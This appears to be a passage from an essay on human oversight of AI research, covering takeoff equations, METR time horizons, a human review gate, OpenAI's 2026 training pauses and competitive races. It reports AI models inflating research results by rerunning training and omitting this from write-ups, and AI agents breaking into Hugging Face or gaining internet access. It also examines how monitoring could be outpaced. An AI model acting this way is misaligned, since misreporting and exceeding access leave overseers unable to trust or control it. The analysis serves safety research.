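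Suppose AI reviewers approve 100,000 designs, of which 100 have a dangerous flaw. A human panel catches half of the flawed designs but wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the sound ones, so it prevents 50 accidents and blocks about 1,000 good designs. If the AI improves until only one approved design in 100,000 is flawed, the panel still blocks about 1,000 good designs but has only an even chance of preventing one accident. That might be worthwhile for a terawatt power plant, but it would not be for most products. People would then value human understanding for its own sake, or because they wanted to govern themselves, but it would no longer make them much safer.

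The weak point in this argument is that somebody has to establish the improved error rate of one flawed design in 100,000, and for rare disasters there is no long record to count. If the only evidence comes from other AI systems, people are relying on AI to establish its own reliability, which Heidari and Mohseni warn against. The critics' argument is stronger where failures are common enough to measure and small enough to survive.

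Even if understanding remained useful as a safeguard, people might stop paying for it, as Berkeley professor Gireeja Ranade worries in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026). Ranade expects AI to become good at asking questions and giving clear explanations too, once there are benchmarks for them. If one mathematician with AI can do the work of five or ten, universities may ask why they should keep their departments at their present size. Students already ask whether a doctorate is worth the effort, and many in Ranade's laboratory who would once have applied for one now prefer to go straight into industry.

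Ranade calls this a public goods problem. Everyone benefits if a society has people who can examine AI's ideas, but each university saves money by leaving the training to others, much as copiers in Rogers' model leave the investigating to others. A country also couldn't keep only the best few, because it has to train tens of thousands of students to find them, and most of those students need the prospect of a steady job. Sahai's reserve would therefore need public money for many years, including long periods when AI seemed to work well without the reserve.

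### Fields without a proof checker

Even for the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check the formal statements themselves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines of Lean that contain them. Alpöge also proved a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The formal statement covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Including 0 would make it false, because some of these functions have a column of zeros there, and a narrower strip would leave out part of the hypothesis. Reading those lines takes expertise, but people only have to read about twenty, because the kernels check the other 17 million.

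Few other fields can reduce what people must judge to something so short. The claim "This plant cannot fail dangerously" is short, but its truth depends on materials, operators and weather, which no formal definition fully captures. People judge such claims partly by following the reasoning behind them, so they become worse at judging them when they can no longer follow it.

A proof checker also made it safe to rewrite the proof. Sernau's team could let Claude replace almost all of the code because any mistake would have shown up when the kernels ran. But if an AI cut a 60,000-page safety analysis to 300 pages, no program could confirm that it had kept every important exception. No program could confirm that an explanation of a proof is right, either. A guide to the Riemann proof could explain clearly but wrongly why the ceiling holds, and readers would discover the mistake only by trying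 to use the explanation, for instance to fill one of Rubinstein's thirteen gaps or to prove something new.

Mathematicians can also wait to understand an AI's discovery. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the result would stay true however many years they took to understand the proof, and hardly anyone would suffer in the meantime. By contrast, patients who need a new drug and countries short of electricity have strong reasons to use an AI's discovery before anyone can explain it.

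## Whether human learning and oversight would slow or smooth a takeoff

Mathematicians could take their time studying the Riemann proof because nothing else had to wait for them. In AI research, however, if companies refused to build on an AI's discovery until people understood it, the speed of human learning would limit the speed of a takeoff. Human understanding could also make a takeoff smoother without slowing it, and in some ways could speed it up.

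### What human understanding could change

Engineers who have learned from one AI model have less catching up to do when the next one arrives. But they also build that next model sooner, so their learning smooths the takeoff without slowing it.

A company or regulator can instead bar anyone from using an AI's work until people have understood it, which is the most direct way to slow a takeoff.

Understanding can also spread between companies, which makes it harder for any of them to leap far ahead. Tomasik collects several arguments for expecting this. The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, never saw one choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He thinks a project much better at learning in general would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Anders Sandberg adds that as knowledge grows,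 a project needs more kinds of specialist, so a small group cannot easily get ahead in everything. If know-how spreads, the leading company gains less from each discovery, but every company can use it. The field may therefore move faster while companies stay closer together.

Finally, researchers who understand AI systems can warn of a dangerous ability before it arrives. Companies or governments can then slow down on purpose, if someone with the power to stop the work believes the warning.

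Understanding AI can also help people build stronger AI, whereas the argument so far assumes that it mainly helps them cope with AI. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that language models contain parts that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it. In 2022 Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used that ability as a test when they designed H3, a language model meant to process long texts with less computation than a Transformer. METR's study of research at Anthropic also suggests that such knowledge can help developers, since the company redacted evidence that it thought could speed up its rivals. Neither case shows how large the effect is. The redactions also limit the spread of know-how, because a company has a reason to keep an insight secret if it expects its rivals to benefit from it.

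### When AI improves itself

Tomasik uses two simple equations to describe how AI might grow. Let *I* be the intelligence of an AI system and *t* the time in years. While human engineers do the work, their ability stays roughly constant, so the system gains the same amount each year:

d*I*/d*t* = *c*

Once the system does its own engineering, its rate of improvement depends on how intelligent it already is:

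d*I*/d*t* = *kI*

The first equation gives a straight line and the second an exponential curve, *I* = *I*₀e^(*kt*), where *I*₀ is the starting level.

Suppose engineers have been improving a system by 10 points a year, and it takes over the work from them when it reaches 100 points. If it is as good at the work as they were, *k* is 0.1 and it also improves by 10 points a year at first. The handover causes no jump, and after five years the system has 165 points, compared with the 150 it would have reached under the engineers. If it works ten times as fast as they did, *k* is 1 and it passes 2,000 points in three years, which would be a fast but still continuous takeoff.

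The second equation assumes that improvements stay equally easy to find. If they get harder, the rate of improvement may rise less than in proportion to intelligence, for instance with its square root. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, the rate may rise more than in proportion, for instance with the square. Starting from 100 points and 10 points a year in every case, the results are very different:

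| Rate of improvement | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 150 | 190 | 400 |
| Proportional to √*I* | 156 | 210 | 625 |
| Proportional to *I* | 165 | 246 | 2,009 |
| Proportional to *I*² | 200 | 1,000 | No answer |

In the last row, *I* becomes infinite after ten years, so some factor missing from the equation would have to limit its growth before then. The rows are similar for the first few years, so it is hard to tell from early data which one the world is following.

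Computing power is one thing the equations leave out. Tomasik's example is AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal intelligence that would take an astronomical amount of computation to run. Many gains in AI also come from more data, which takes hardware to collect. J. Storrs Hall objects that a system improving itself into a world power would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and that it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people do.

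It is also doubtful that *c* is constant, because engineers learn over time and already use AI in their work. Growth today comes from both people and machines, and the machines' share is rising. This gradual handover is smoother than a switch from one equation to the other.

Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, now divides self-improvement into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In November, Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that the first link was much stronger than expected. The second remains uncertain because research also needs computing power for experiments, which could limit how much extra labour adds. AI had already roughly doubled the pace at one company without reaching that limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views about it, but the limit could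 still take effect later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow.

### The time people take to understand

Neither of Tomasik's equations includes any time for people to understand what the AI has done. Suppose that understanding takes a share *s* of all research time, and that AI does the rest of the work *k* times as fast as before (*k* is now a speed-up, not a growth rate). If the research waits for people to finish, the total speed-up is

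1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

In computer engineering, Amdahl's law describes how the part of a task that isn't sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. A project might once have taken 100 days, including 20 for people to understand the results. If AI does the other 80 days of work 100 times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of about 4.8. If AI also helps people learn three times as fast, it takes about 7.5 days, a speed-up of about 13. If AI does everything 100 times as fast, with no human step, it takes one day, a speed-up of 100.

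| Speed-up of the AI's part | Total speed-up with the human step | Total without it | Gain from dropping the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 3.6 | 10 | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 21 times |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1,000 | 201 times |

With the human step in place, research can never go more than five times as fast, because that step still takes 20 days however good the AI becomes. The step also smooths out sudden changes in the AI's speed. If AI's own research speed jumped from 10 times the old rate to 1,000 times, the overall speed of research would rise only from 3.6 to 5.0 times the old rate. The step limits how often discoveries come through, but a single discovery could still be a large jump.

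The same arithmetic gives companies a reason to remove the human step. If AI only doubles the speed of its part, dropping that step makes research 20 per cent faster, which may not be worth the mistakes that people would have caught. If AI does its part 100 times as fast, people account for 96 per cent of the project's length, so a manager can save much more time only by cutting the human work.

Better teaching gives a company less reason to remove people from the research process. If people learn three times as fast, removing them speeds research up by a factor of 7.5 instead of 21. But it also makes takeoff almost three times as fast as it would be with the same gate and no AI teaching. A gate also limits the harm if interpretability speeds up capability research. Doubling the AI's speedup from 100 to 200 raises the overall speedup only from 4.8 to 4.9 while the human step remains, but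 doubles it once that step is removed.

A gate that requires people only to check AI's work slows progress much less than one that requires them to know what the AI knows. If checking took 2 per cent of the original time, the total speed-up would be about 34. With the stricter gate, the speed-up would fall from 4.8 to about 2.5 if AI's ideas became so unfamiliar that people needed twice as long to understand them.

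The formula also assumes that research pauses until people understand the latest results. A company could instead let its AI continue while its staff studied last month's results. Human learning would then not slow research, and the staff would fall further behind each month. This happened in mathematics in 2026, when new theorems arrived long before anyone had digested the old ones.

For many people, AI is still far from a hundredfold speed-up. The blogger dynomight estimates being about 50 per cent more productive with it. A worker could get that gain by spending 20 per cent of the original time on understanding, at the old pace, and doing the rest about 1.7 times as fast, or by handing a third of the work to AI, getting it back almost instantly and doing everything else at the old pace. One person's estimate is weak evidence about AI companies, but at speeds like these, people lose very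 little by continuing to understand their own work.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how fast AI is gaining the skills that AI research needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as

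*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*)

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time.

According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that makes

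2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

so horizons grow tenfold. They stood at about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already estimated tenfold growth in early 2026, up from threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable part of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

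These hours measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long a person needs to understand the model's solution. A task counts as solved if a program accepts the answer, whether or not anyone has read it. Some solutions take minutes to understand, such as a program that runs faster because of one changed line, but others might take longer to understand than to produce. A tenfold rise in the horizon could therefore have little effect on how well people understand the model's solutions, or it could leave them far behind.

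A supervisor also can't use the horizon to decide which tasks to leave unchecked. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its human testers have little background on each task, like new employees, so an expert who already knows the project would usually be faster.

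Models do worse where a person has to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's less clear-cut tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that developers can train models more easily in these subjects because software can check the answers.

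Human judgement may therefore already slow AI development, even without a rule requiring it. If only people can tell whether a research proposal is good, a company needs their judgements to train a model to write good proposals, and people judge slowly. This slowdown would end once AI could grade such work well enough, or once companies trusted it to.

### A failed experiment and a shorter forecast

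In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors and no internet access. They had to beat SDPO, a method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

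Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 per cent when Owen and Bye compared training runs of similar length. Most of the method also seemed to come from earlier work. Fable 5's technique did not help. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training did better but still fell short, which suggests that implementing a known idea was also difficult.

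Both models inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye conclude that a human would have to check all such research carefully, which reduces its value. In terms of the gate, unreliable AI researchers increase the share of time that people must spend. A company that dropped the human step would save that time but might build its next model on results that were noise.

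A month later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a much more dramatic conclusion about the same field. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that its forecasts had barely changed. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive of the group's earlier forecasts had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent.

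They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the best human team in the world with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several methods lie behind the forecast for AI researchers:

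| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

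The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Owen and Bye tested public models working without people, while METR studied a company where people and unreleased models work together. By the formula for the gate, progress can be 1.7 times as fast even if 59 per cent of the work, whether human thought or slow experiments, goes no faster. AI can therefore speed up research substantially long before it can replace researchers.

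The forecast that AI will do without people by the end of 2027 also requires AI to get much better at the parts of research that people still do, including choosing ideas and reporting results honestly. Owen and Bye's results suggest that AI has a long way to go, although they also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's study, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also admit that they could not establish why their own model had been so wrong, which is a reason to trust its new dates less, as they could be too early or too late.

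Kokotajlo, who helped write both forecasts, discussed them with Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's November podcast. They give different odds for an explosion in AI capability mainly because they disagree about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself using a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed data. Erdil says this could produce something like ten years of progress in six months, but thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence. Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects AI's present weaknesses to fade quickly afterwards, including its need for far more examples than people require to learn the same thing.

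Human oversight matters most if Kokotajlo is right. A software-only loop does not have to wait for factories, clinical trials or new computers, so human approval might be its only slow step. If Erdil is right, shortages of computing power and data will probably slow AI anyway, and people will have longer to learn from it. Erdil's forecasts for the coming year are modest by comparison, and include AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control a robot to fold laundry at about human speed.

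Patel reports that the two still agreed on more than he had expected. Both think the danger is serious enough under either forecast that society needs a sensible plan.

### When OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence on whether oversight can control the pace of AI development. On 18 August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was also delaying its largest planned training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave well. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an unreleased model called Astra had shown early signs of critical hacking ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused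 development in response to safety concerns.

OpenAI had partly made this decision in advance. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development if a model crossed the critical threshold. The warning therefore worked much like the stock exchange's circuit breaker, except that OpenAI can change its own rule and was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause.

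Within weeks, OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, a complete halt of 25 days would leave them about 15 per cent shorter than they would otherwise have been:

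1 − 2^(−25/110) ≈ 0.15

The actual effect was probably smaller because OpenAI stopped only part of its work, though security changes also delayed research outside the pauses. Oversight therefore limited the speed of research, but only for a few weeks at one company.

OpenAI also did not wait for people to understand its models. Most of the work it describes went into isolating computers from the internet, widening its monitoring and adding safety training. These measures help people judge how models behave and stop them when necessary, but they don't teach people much more of what the models know.

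OpenAI's layered monitoring also leaves as little as possible to people. If its AI investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff receive an urgent alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A slow human response therefore stops the activity instead of letting it continue. But an AI working at 100 times human speed could do 50 hours of human work in those 30 minutes, before anyone intervened.

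OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If computing power were the only limit, a research programme running 100 times as fast as before would slow to about 83 times, compared with 4.8 times under the human gate in the earlier example. An automated gate slows work by a fixed proportion, while a human gate slows it by a larger proportion as AI gets faster, so companies will find the automated kind much easier to keep. OpenAI already expects models to do most of its security work soon, because safeguards could then improve along with the models they guard against. People would still have to judge whether the automated gate worked.

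### Who would wait

A company that keeps the human step has to consider rivals that might drop it. Suppose two companies have AI that does its part of the research 100 times as fast as people did, but only one company waits for its staff to understand each result. The company that doesn't wait would do as much research in a month as the careful one would in 21 months. If the AI were only twice as fast as people, the careful company would be about six days behind after a month.

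Market pressure is likely to preserve the human judgement that makes research accurate but wear away the judgement that protects outsiders. A company that believed Fable 5's inflated results would waste money on a useless method, so it has its own reasons to check them. It has much less reason to pay for checks that mostly benefit others, such as making sure that a model will not attack another company's computers.

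OpenAI's pause in August shows that a company can accept some delay while its main rival carries on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both companies were preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers if it had not paused, so competition for staff can favour caution. But Freedman thought the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for companies to verify alignment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In Toner's view, companies should aim to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather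 than agree on a fixed delay.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, linked the company's new safeguards to what others might build, stressing the urgency of preparing "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A company that expects others to reach the same point soon will doubt that its own restraint gives the world much more time.

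States face a similar problem, with no government above them to impose a rule. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights. Christiano proposes a pause based on the same worry. But the risk of theft also makes racing less attractive, because the country that gets ahead might soon have to share what it gained.

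It is uncertain how dangerous it would be to finish second in a race to superintelligence. Tomasik points out that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. A country with the only superintelligence might be equally restrained, or might outcompete the others economically. But Tomasik adds that AI would allow much more surveillance and control than was possible in the 1940s, so this monopoly could last. A government that took the possibility of a lasting monopoly seriously would be reluctant to wait for its scientists to understand each advance unless it knew its rivals were waiting too. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

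A rule that required everyone to include the human step would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but anyone who secretly broke it would gain. In the earlier example, cheating speeds research up by 20 per cent when AI does its part twice as fast, and 21-fold when AI does it 100 times as fast. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep if governments made it early. But that may also be when they find it hardest to agree, because the danger is less obvious, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

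Governments would also need to detect cheating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that AI progress had not sped up, apart from one step when Anthropic introduced Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic chose to share that evidence, which a company secretly breaking an agreement would not do.
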